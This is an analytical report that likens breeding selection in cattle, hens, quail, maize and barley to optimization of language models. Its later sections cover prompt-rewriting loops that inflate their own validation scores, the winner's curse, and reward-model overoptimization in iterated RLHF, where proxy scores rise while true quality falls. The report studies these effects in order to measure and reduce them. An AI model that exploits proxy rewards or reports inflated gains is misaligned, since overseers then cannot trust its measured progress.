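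Despite this, 32 per cent of Finnish, 23 per cent of Swedish and 13 per cent of Danish Red cattle carry the deletion. It could spread because its benefit grows with the number of carriers, while its harm grows with the square of that number. When 1 per cent of animals are carriers, random mating gives two copies to only one embryo in 40,000, so a breeder who checked for harm at that stage would have found almost none. At 32 per cent, one embryo in 39 gets two copies.

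Kadri and colleagues think the deletion itself probably causes both effects, but they can't rule out a separate variant nearby that raises milk production. Selection for milk would spread the deletion either way. They count the deletion as at least the seventh case in livestock where a harmful variant stays common because animals with one copy benefit.

### What happened when fertility entered the index

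Breeders responded by adding fertility to the selection index, in Norway in 1972, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2003. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, followed the results in Israel. They measured fertility as 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needs to conceive, so a cow that conceives on the second attempt scores 50.

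The average breeding value for this measure fell by about 1.1 points between cows born in 1981 and those born in 2000, then rose by 2.9 points by 2018. It rose even though protein yield still had the greatest weight in the index and fertility had a heritability of only 0.05 and a genetic correlation of −0.38 with protein. At that correlation, about 86 per cent of the genetic variance in fertility is unrelated to protein, so breeders could improve both.

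But actual fertility kept falling, from 55.6 for cows born in 1983 to 46.5 for those born in 2018. Non-genetic changes must therefore have lowered it by about 11 points, far more than selection raised it. In the United States, *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that pregnancy rates have risen since 2000, and by more than genetic improvement alone would explain. It attributes the rise to both selection and better management, including programmes that time inseminations. The rise began before fertility was added to the US index, so adding it can't have started the rise.

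Weller and colleagues also compared ten years of genetic gains in Israel with the gains expected from the index. Fertility, udder health and length of productive life improved more than expected, and milk, fat and protein improved less. They had set the selection intensity so that the expected total economic gain would match the actual total, so the comparison tests only how the gain was divided among traits. They suggest that one reason may be that farmers prefer fertile bulls, which adds selection that the index doesn't include.

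The previous section explained why joint selection should make the genetic correlation between two traits more negative as the variants that improve both become universal. But in Israel, the correlation between protein and fertility stayed between −0.37 and −0.38 over about 30 years, and no trait's heritability fell. When very many genes affect a trait, the useful variants apparently take much longer to become universal than in a six-locus example.

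### Fast growth and aggressive hens

Broiler chickens selected for rapid growth are prone to lameness and heart failure and tend to have weaker immune systems. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* cites a meta-analysis by Van der Most and others, which found that selection for faster growth had a large negative effect on immune function. It also cites a 1998 review in which Rauw and others concluded that highly productive animals are at greater risk of behavioural, physiological and immunological problems. The proposed explanation is that selection for production diverts an animal's limited resources from functions that the breeding goal leaves out. Van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, similarly blame past breeding goals that focused on growth and neglected fertility, health and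 welfare.

If resources are limited, production should eventually stop rising. Livestock show no clear sign of this, and *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection* suggests that abundant feed may have hidden the limit.

Laying hens posed a different problem because each hen's egg count depended on her cage mates. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* reports that the most productive hens in a coop are also the most aggressive. They peck and even cannibalize the others, so breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can lower total egg production.

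William Muir selected whole groups instead. He housed hens from the same sire family together in cages of nine, and kept or rejected the family according to the group's performance. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. That was similar to the mortality of unselected hens living alone, which had no cage mates to attack them.

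A small extension of the breeder's equation explains the difference. Let D be the effect of a hen's genes on her own egg count, and A their effect on the count of each cage mate. In a cage of nine, her genes contribute T = D + 8A to total production. If cage mates are unrelated, selecting hens on their own counts changes the average T in proportion to

Var(D) + 8 × Cov(D, A)

Suppose D has a standard deviation of 1, A has a standard deviation of 0.25, and their correlation is −0.6. The covariance is then −0.15 and the expression equals −0.2, so total production falls even though breeders select the best layers. The nine hens' counts add up to the sum of their T values plus noise, so selecting on the cage total raises T on average. Housing full sisters together also helps. It raises the expression to 1.2, because an aggressive hen's sisters tend to be aggressive towards her.

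Experiments with Japanese quail support this account. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines selected for weight over 23 hatches. The line selected only on direct effects did not get heavier, and deaths rose by 0.32 per hatch. The line selected on an index that included effects on cage mates gained 0.52 grams per hatch. *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* reports a later experiment in which weight increased about ten times as much when the birds shared cages with relatives as when breeders grouped them at random.

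### A statistical model as the proxy

*Genomic selection* is the closest parallel to a reward model. Breeders measure a *training population* of plants or animals and record their DNA at thousands of *markers*, places where it commonly varies. They fit a model that estimates each marker's effect, and rank new candidates by adding up the effects of the markers they carry. In a reward model, human judgements take the place of the measurements.

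The main attraction of genomic selection is speed, because breeders can choose parents before the candidates are old enough to measure. Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, split a commercial egg-laying line in two. In three years, one half went through four generations of genomic selection and the other through two generations of conventional selection. The researchers added new measurements to the training data every generation, and the genomic half ended up better on most of the 16 traits in the index. But inbreeding rose faster in the genomic half, although they had designed the two programmes to have equal rates.

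Most markers don't affect a trait themselves. They predict it because animals usually inherit them together with a nearby gene that affects it, an association breeders call *linkage disequilibrium*. Reproduction gradually breaks up these associations, and selection creates new ones that weren't in the model's training data. The model's *accuracy*, the correlation between predicted and true breeding values, therefore tends to fall. Accuracy corresponds to the proxy-target correlation.

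### Three cycles in maize

In *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*, Polzer, Auinger and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in a replicated experiment. They trained a model on 899 inbred lines from three landraces, which are traditional farm varieties. They wanted young plants to grow taller without changing their final height. From 402 lines of one landrace, they chose the 20 best and split them by odd and even rank to run the experiment twice. In each of the next two cycles, they used the same model to choose 30 to 40 parents from about 1,000 plants, without measuring any of them. Finally, they grew inbred lines from every cycle together in field trials.

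Early height increased by about two standard deviations in total. Most of the gain, 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations, came from the first round, when the model was ranking lines it had been trained on. The model predicted further gains in both replicates, but field trials confirmed them only in the second replicate, at 0.20 to 0.25 standard deviations per cycle. Final height, which was meant to stay constant, fell in the first replicate and rose in the second.

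The table shows the model's accuracy for height at the later of two early growth stages and for flowering time, which the researchers did not select on. They excluded the unselected test lines from the training data to make the comparison fair.

| Lines tested | Early height, replicate 1 | Early height, replicate 2 | Flowering, replicate 1 | Flowering, replicate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
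| Cycle 1 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Cycle 2 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Cycle 3 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cycle 2, after adding cycle 1 to the training data | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Cycle 3, after adding cycles 1 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Accuracy fell sharply only for early height. It changed little for flowering time and for final height, which the researchers were trying to keep constant. If the number of generations had been the main cause, accuracy should have fallen for all the traits. Polzer and colleagues suggest that selection created new associations between markers and genes for early height. They also think selection quickly fixed the variants with large effects, leaving mostly small effects that the model had estimated poorly. A score becomes less accurate among candidates that pass a strict first filter for a similar reason.

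Retraining recovered part of the loss. In the second replicate, training on 100 lines from cycle 1 predicted cycle 3 with an accuracy of 0.42, slightly better than the 0.39 from training on the 794 original lines. But newer data did not always help, and adding only cycle 2 to the original data lowered the accuracy to 0.34.

These estimates are imprecise because each is based on about 100 lines. In the first replicate, the declines from the unselected lines to cycles 2 and 3 were not statistically significant. The recovery in cycle 3 of the second replicate, before any retraining, is hard to explain. The replicates differed mainly in which good lines founded them. The first had ten founders and the second had eight, because two of the chosen lines left no offspring. Chance in the choice of founders can therefore matter a great deal.

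In a companion experiment that complicates the pattern, Rivera-Poulsen, Polzer and colleagues (2025, *Rapid cycling genomic selection in maize landraces*) selected for total plant yield while trying to hold height and flowering time steady. Yield rose by about 10 per cent over three cycles, with 6 per cent coming in the first, but plants also became about 13 cm taller and flowered more than two days later. The model's accuracy in predicting yield fell from 0.67 to 0.30 by cycle 2, and retraining raised it to 0.52.

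In this experiment, accuracy fell most for a trait outside the selection index, the share of dry matter in the harvest, where it dropped from 0.53 to 0.10 by cycle 3. Rivera-Poulsen and colleagues suspect that producing the inbred lines unintentionally favoured early-maturing plants, and they tested only 28 lines from cycle 3. Even so, a model can lose accuracy for a trait that breeders are not selecting.

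### What happens after more cycles

Field experiments rarely last long enough to show the eventual effects of selecting with an outdated model, so researchers use simulations. *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection* (Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues, 2017) simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding, starting from the real marker data of 764 lines. In each cycle, the model ranked 1,000 candidates and the top 100 became parents. The simulation then either left the model unchanged or added measurements of 150 candidates to its training data.

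For the first few cycles, updating the model made little difference to the average true value of the candidates, but the accuracy of the model without updates was already falling fast. By about the eighth cycle, true value in the population selected with that model had stopped rising because selection was now acting on noise. This population still had more genetic variance at the end than any population with an updated model.

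Updating with almost any candidates prevented this plateau during the simulation. Measuring the highest-ranked candidates worked better at first than measuring the lowest-ranked, because most of the highest-ranked became parents of the next generation, but the choice mattered little in the long run. Discarding the oldest data as new data arrived gave slightly higher accuracy in later cycles than keeping everything, even though it left a smaller training set.

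In an earlier barley simulation, *Dynamics of long-term genomic selection* (Jannink, 2010) found that gains almost stopped after about 12 cycles, even when breeders kept updating the model, because rapid selection had eliminated many rare but beneficial variants before they could spread. Giving extra weight to rare markers that the model estimated to be beneficial raised the final gain by an average of 22 per cent and reduced gains in the early cycles only slightly.

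### Why a plateau and not a fall?

True value leveled off when Neyhart and colleagues left their model unchanged, whereas the gold reward fell in the experiment of Gao and colleagues. By Robertson's theorem, the two results differ in the covariance between true value and relative fitness. If a model has become uninformative, this covariance is zero and the average true value does not change. The average falls only if the covariance is negative, meaning that candidates the model ranks higher tend to have lower true value.

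Genomic models of this kind have some protection against that. They shrink each estimated marker effect towards zero to allow for noise. If the model's assumptions hold, each estimate equals the marker's expected true effect given the training data. Predictions and true values are both sums of these effects, so the expected true value of any combination of markers equals its prediction, however extreme. Choosing candidates with higher predictions therefore can't lower the expected true value. Over generations, the markers become less closely associated with the genes, which moves their expected effects closer to zero but doesn't systematically reverse them.

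A reward model has no such guarantee. The quality of an answer isn't a sum of separate features, and a neural network can give a very high score to an answer unlike anything in its training data. A language model can also produce such answers, whereas a breeding population mostly recombines variants that were already in the training population.

The contrast also depends on which trait we plot. The barley simulation tracked the same trait that the model had learned to predict. The dairy record also shows only steady improvement if we look at milk alone. A gold reward model is supposed to represent everything a user wants, so damage to a neglected quality lowers the gold score. A combined score for milk and fertility would also show a decline if it gave fertility enough weight.

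Real populations could also do worse than the simulated barley. Neyhart and colleagues assumed that gene effects add up, so inbreeding did no direct harm. In many species, inbreeding reduces health and fertility because more offspring inherit two copies of a harmful variant such as the cattle deletion. Inbreeding rose fastest in the simulation when the model received no updates, so an outdated model in such a species might cause a decline instead of a plateau. Natural selection provides some protection, since infertile animals leave few descendants. Bad answers that score well on a reward model have no similar safeguard against them unless the developer adds one.

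Gains from selection by a reward model also level off when the model's errors are independent of quality and their tails are not too heavy, as an earlier section showed. Breeders and developers can measure the correlation between score and true value among the newest candidates to tell whether to expect a plateau or a decline. In cycle 2 of the second maize replicate, this correlation was −0.07, close to the zero that would produce a plateau. But with about 100 lines, the margin of error is at least 0.2 either way, too wide to tell whether the model has stopped helping or begun to do harm.

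## Do repeated rounds on language models behave as the theory says?

For a single round, they largely do. The share of a winning prompt's lead that turns out to be real is close to what the breeder's equation implies. The theory is a poorer guide to a whole run, because developers usually score every round on the same test questions, while the equation assumes fresh ones. Retrained reward models raise a different problem. Their errors are mostly systematic, so the effect of retraining depends on which outputs people label. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own.)

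### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang ran the most direct test. In their loop, a language model solves a task by following a written instruction. Each round, the same model receives the instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a selection set of n questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. It uses the same n questions every round, usually for 20 rounds.

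The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 categories by the type of answer they call for, Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, and GSM8K. The researchers also scored instructions on 600 questions held out from the loop. These came from the same pool as the selection set and were marked by the same rule, so held-out accuracy is the true objective and the selection score is a noisy measurement of it. The experiments therefore test the theory of noise, but they can't show what happens when a score rewards the wrong thing.

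In Hu and Tang's model, a rewrite's measured gain is its true gain plus two errors. One comes from the current instruction's score, and all four rewrites share it. The other is the rewrite's own. The shared error cancels when we compare the rewrites with each other, so the reliability is

h_w² = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true gains within a round and e is the standard deviation of the rewrites' own errors. The best of four rewrites leads the average one by κ₄√(s² + e²) on the selection set, and the fraction h_w² of that lead is real. On fresh questions the shared error averages zero, so the winner's measured gain is too high by an average of

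(1 − h_w²) × κ₄ × √(s² + e²)

This is the *winner's curse*. Suppose s is 7 percentage points and e is 5.6, a plausible value for 16 questions. Reliability is then 0.61, and the winner's gain looks 3.6 points larger than it is. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.4 points, reliability rises to 0.96, and the overstatement falls to 0.3 points.

The formula describes the best rewrite before the loop decides whether to adopt it. As shown earlier, the proxy score overstates the gain by more for harmful rewrites that the loop adopts.

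### How much of the winner's lead was real?

To check the reliability term, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite from a set of runs on all 600 held-out questions. They then randomly chose n of those questions for selection and used the rest to estimate true scores. In each round, they picked the rewrite that scored best on the selection questions and compared its lead over the average rewrite on those questions with its lead on the rest. They repeated this for 200 splits, nine combinations of model, task and software, and values of n from 8 to 256.

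With 16 questions, 1 to 51 per cent of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. The model's predictions of this share were off by 6.4 percentage points on average when true gains were assumed to be normally distributed, and by 3.4 points when their actual distribution was used. The normal version overestimated the share where the gains had heavy tails. A few disastrous rewrites add a lot to the variance of true gains, which raises the calculated reliability, but these rewrites are rarely among the top scorers.

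These predictions used inputs from the same runs as the outcomes, so the small errors support the form of the equation more than its use as a forecast. In a harder test, the researchers estimated reliability using only data a loop would have recorded up to that round. The average error rose to 0.10, with little bias. Estimates from a single run were much less precise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 at n = 16.

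In the same runs, rewriting rarely helped after the first round. On TREC, 75 to 100 per cent of first-round rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. In later rounds across all tasks, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write them made little difference. In the recursion derived earlier, incomplete transmission or negative drift can cause such losses, and these runs don't separate the two.

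### What happened over 20 rounds

Hu and Tang then set out five hypotheses in a written plan before running new loops, with eight runs for each setting. The table shows, in percentage points, the final results of adopting any rewrite that scores higher. The gap is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | True gain, n = 16 | True gain, n = 256 | Gap, n = 16 | Gap, n = 256 |
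|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256, as the theory of noise predicts. A larger selection set also produced better instructions on TREC, but it made no clear difference on GSM8K, where there was little to gain.

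One prediction failed, because the new runs did not clearly reproduce an earlier loss of true accuracy. In exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had lost an average of 5.4 points, although with only three runs this could have been chance. The eight new runs lost an average of 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four ended below their starting point. Their selection scores still rose by 12.5 points, even though true accuracy did not improve.

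Starting from a good instruction made the misreporting easier to see. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, got essentially all its improvement from its first rewrite. When the researchers restarted it from a competent instruction with 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and 0.2 points.

### Why reusing the questions matters

The current instruction is as likely to score too high as too low on a fresh selection set. But if the set is reused, the instruction was probably chosen partly because it got lucky on the same questions. Every later rewrite has to beat that lucky score, so a better rewrite may be rejected, which Hu and Tang call *lock-in*.

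Suppose an instruction that is right 60 per cent of the time answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly. A rewrite that is right 70 per cent of the time has only about a one in four chance of beating 12, if its errors are independent. If the loop scored both instructions on 16 new questions, the rewrite would win about two times in three. But reuse also blocks bad changes. A rewrite that is right only 55 per cent of the time has a 3 per cent chance of beating the lucky score of 12, compared with about a 32 per cent chance of beating the original instruction on new questions.

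The next table shows how much the measured gains of adopted rewrites were overstated, alongside the fresh-question model's estimates of that overstatement. The estimates account for the loop adopting only rewrites with a positive measured gain, and they use average effects and spreads from a separate pilot. "Later" means the loop had already adopted at least one rewrite.

| Questions | First round, observed | First round, model | Later, observed | Later, model |
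|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

In the first round, before the loop has selected on the questions, the average observed and estimated overstatements agree well. Individual settings agree less well. With 16 questions on Banking77, for example, the observed overstatement was 12.9 points and the estimate was 7.0. Later changes overstated their gains by about half as much as the model implies, which fits lock-in, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

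Smaller overstatements still add up. With 16 questions, the current instruction's selection score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20 (after subtracting the starting instruction's own error). Reusing the same questions makes noise act somewhat like a reward model's bias, because scoring the same instruction on them again reproduces the error. Unlike that bias, the error shrinks if the developer uses a larger set of questions from the start.

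Using new questions every round would prevent this build-up, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better instruction. In a small test on TREC with 64 questions, three runs with new questions each round adopted 33 rewrites in total, while three runs that reused their questions adopted 16. The true gain was 14.4 points with new questions and 21.3 with reused ones. Reusing questions sets an unfairly high bar for adopting a rewrite, which can help when most rewrites are harmful.

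### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares loops that keep any change that scores better to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. In runs with small Qwen2.5 models and no large improvement to find, such loops adopted 13 to 21 changes each. In a separate check on 120 questions, 72 to 100 per cent of these changes showed no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The check counted all of the largest model's changes as false, but that model lost no accuracy, because the count includes changes with no effect. Requiring stronger evidence before adopting a change seems an obvious remedy for loops that adopt too many changes by luck.

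ZayxShawn proposes testing a new prompt against the current one with a series of bets. The stake starts at 1 and changes only on questions that exactly one of the two prompts answers correctly. It grows by half when the new prompt is correct and halves when the current one is. The loop adopts the new prompt once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A prompt that is no better than the current one has at most a 5 per cent chance of being adopted, however long the test runs.

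In ZayxShawn's experiments with one large improvement planted among the proposals, the rule adopted that improvement every time and nothing else. But the 5 per cent limit applies to each decision, so a run that tests 20 useless prompts may adopt up to one of them on average. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several rewrites before testing, or reusing the questions, invalidates even the limit for a single decision.

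They tried three other rules in whole runs with 16 questions:

- A standard significance test at the 5 per cent level gave up 7.4 points of true gain on TREC for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, compared with adopting anything that scored higher.
- Choosing the best rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind on average across the four settings, with a standard error of 1.2.
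- A Bayesian rule, which used a pilot run to estimate each rewrite's true gain, ended 2.1 points behind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead, so a sizeable benefit is unlikely.

The Bayesian rule had done better when the researchers tested single decisions on fresh questions. Keep-if-better lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better by adopting a rewrite in 8 per cent of decisions instead of 44 per cent. In the whole runs, however, keep-if-better adopted only 69 rewrites in 640 rounds, or 11 per cent. Lock-in may already have limited its adoptions, in which case a stricter rule would have less harm to prevent and could still reject the valuable early rewrites.

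Lock-in may also explain why Hu and Tang's planned runs did not reproduce the damage that ZayxShawn found. ZayxShawn's models sampled their answers at random in those runs, so the same prompt could score differently on the same questions. If the loop rescored the current prompt each round, a lucky high score would not last, and later changes would be accepted more easily.

### Two prompt optimizers

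Hu and Tang also measured two widely used programs, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA keeps generating new instructions from those that have scored well. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of candidate instructions, then searches among them. Both choose instructions by their scores on a validation set that they reuse throughout. The table gives gains over the starting instruction, averaged over five runs, with GEPA stopped after 2,250 evaluations.

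| Optimizer and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures show that the validation score is a poor measure of progress when the validation set is small. They don't call GEPA's published gains into question, because the GEPA paper reports results on separate test sets.

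A larger validation set doubled MIPROv2's true gain on TREC but barely helped GEPA, probably because the two use their evaluations differently. MIPROv2 compared nearly the same instructions with either set, so more questions made its choice more reliable but required 16 times as many evaluations. GEPA had a fixed budget, so it accumulated 91 candidates with 16 questions per validation but only nine with the larger set. Breeders face a similar tradeoff when they must choose between more animals and more measurements.

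The winner's-curse formula, with the number of candidates in place of four, predicted how the overstatement changed with the size of the set, but not how large it was. For GEPA with 16 questions, it predicted 14.1 points on TREC and 12.6 on Banking77, but the observed values were 26.5 and 18.8. The formula treats the candidates as independent draws, but GEPA's candidates descend from others that scored well on the same questions. For MIPROv2 on TREC, it predicted 9.0 points, and the observed value was 5.5. A 16-question test has only 17 possible scores, so candidates often tied, which the normal model doesn't account for.

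### Checking progress on questions the loop never uses

A developer can correct the reported gain without changing the loop. Hu and Tang did this by scoring the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 questions not used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection questions uses over 20 rounds.

In 151 such runs, the true gain averaged 6.2 points, and the gain measured in the loops was an average of 10.8 points too high. The audit removed this bias and cut the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Multiplying each adopted rewrite's measured lead by the estimated reliability also removed most of the average bias and required no extra resources, but the root-mean-square error was still 10.7 points. That method can't detect luck that has accumulated in the current instruction's score, which is the baseline for all its rewrites.

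An error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average gain, so 64 questions are enough to detect a badly inflated report but not to confirm a small improvement. If the difference between two instructions has a variance of 0.2 per question, reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 500 questions. The audit also stays unbiased only as long as nobody selects on it, so a developer who reruns the loop until the audit looks good has turned it into another selection set.

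An audit measures one instruction, but a developer may want to know how well a whole search procedure tends to perform. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a method called SIREN. After a search ends, SIREN freezes the shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. It uses one part to set a weight for each candidate and the other to measure their weighted average performance. Its confidence intervals account for uncertainty about which candidate is best, but not for how the shortlist would vary if the search ran again.

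In the main experiments, a candidate that scores ten percentage points higher than another gets only about 11 per cent more weight, so the estimate is close to an average over the shortlist. The single winner that a developer would deploy may perform differently.

### A formula for retraining reward models

Repeated scoring can't correct a reward model's consistent errors. Developers instead collect new preference labels on the current model's outputs and train a new reward model, much as maize breeders retrain a genomic model with plants from later cycles.

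Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to predict what this should achieve. With a single reward model, the gain in gold score at distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, is d(α − β log d). Suppose a developer covers the same total distance in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each. They make two assumptions:

- α and β stay the same at every stage.
- The distances add up, so each stage covers d/k.

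Each stage then gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k stages together gain

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one reward model gives a gain of 3.1. A second adds 2.1, a third 1.2 and a fourth 0.9, for a total of 7.3.

The α term is assumed to stay constant when the reward model is retrained. In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, α reflects ordinary noise in the proxy and β reflects its failure on unfamiliar outputs. Retraining then helps only with unfamiliar outputs, because it brings the reward model's training data closer to what the language model now writes. Since α is constant by assumption, this doesn't show whether new labels can also reduce noise.

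The formula must also fail at some point, because under it the gain grows without limit as k increases. This happens because the single-stage curve has infinite slope at d = 0, which Gao and colleagues already considered unrealistic. They did not know how small a stage could be before the formula failed, and they left both assumptions for others to test.

### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the process for four rounds. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a language model against a reward model.) A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers, the language model had 410 million, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new proxy and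 then the language model. They ran most versions of the experiment eight times.

Overoptimization shrank over repeated rounds but did not disappear. In the first round, gold scores collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence. When the language model restarted from its original version each round, gold scores stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, and most methods improved little after the third round.

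Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the proxy more data. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had four times as much as one trained only on the latest labels. But proxies trained only on the latest labels also did much better than the first-round proxy, which had the same amount of data. Labels on the current model's outputs must therefore help in some other way too, most likely by correcting errors on outputs the old proxy had rarely seen.

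*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method refits the reward model during training, without new labels, to make it more accurate on the current model's outputs. The method reached a higher final reward than standard training, which stopped improving early. The paper's analysis also finds that standard training may miss the best model even with unlimited data, if the data come only from the original model.

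Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round and found that restarting from the original language model was the most reliable. In breeders' terms, this sets transmission to zero, because the language model keeps nothing from earlier rounds. Only the proxy improves, so the process resembles repeating one round of selection with a better score each time.

Continuing from the latest language model was much riskier. These runs overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that sampled the preference data in the same way but restarted each time improved in every round. The researchers attribute the difference partly to a loss of randomness in the model's outputs. A better proxy can't select good answers that the model no longer produces, just as a breeder can't select variants that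 a population has lost. Runs that started partway between a round's starting model and its final one improved steadily on average, but the worst of them did not recover.

These results don't test Gao and colleagues' formula cleanly. The flattening gains fit the log k term, but the most successful version restarts each round, so its distances don't accumulate across rounds. The version that continues from the latest model is closer to the formula's assumptions, but it failed. α and β had probably changed from their first-round values once the model had lost much of its variety.

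### When retraining reinforces an error

Retraining can also strengthen the errors it is supposed to remove. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a loop in which the language model's outputs become the reward model's next training data. Standard training ignores how these outputs will change later scores. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that accounting for this influence adds a correction to the reward. The version they use in practice lowers the score of outputs that the reward model overrates.

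They first tested this in a simulation with ten variables and a small neural network as the reward model. Under standard training, the simulated policy approached the best solution and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving correct labels. This was most likely when the network was too small to represent the true objective, and a larger network often helped a lot. More labels of the same kind won't fix the problem, because a reward model that can't represent the true objective has to be wrong somewhere, and fitting it more closely to recent outputs can move the error to where the policy goes next.

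The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 500 rounds, each time on whichever of eight answers a retrained reward model scored highest. Another language model then compared the final models on 817 questions. Excluding ties, the model trained with the correction beat the one with standard training 63 per cent of the time. But to choose among the answers, this version used a second model's preferences as a stand-in for human judgement. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model's own scores won 55 per cent, with ties on almost half the questions. The reward model could adjust only its final layer, which limited what it could learn from new labels. The comparisons also don't show whether standard training made the model worse than it was at the start.
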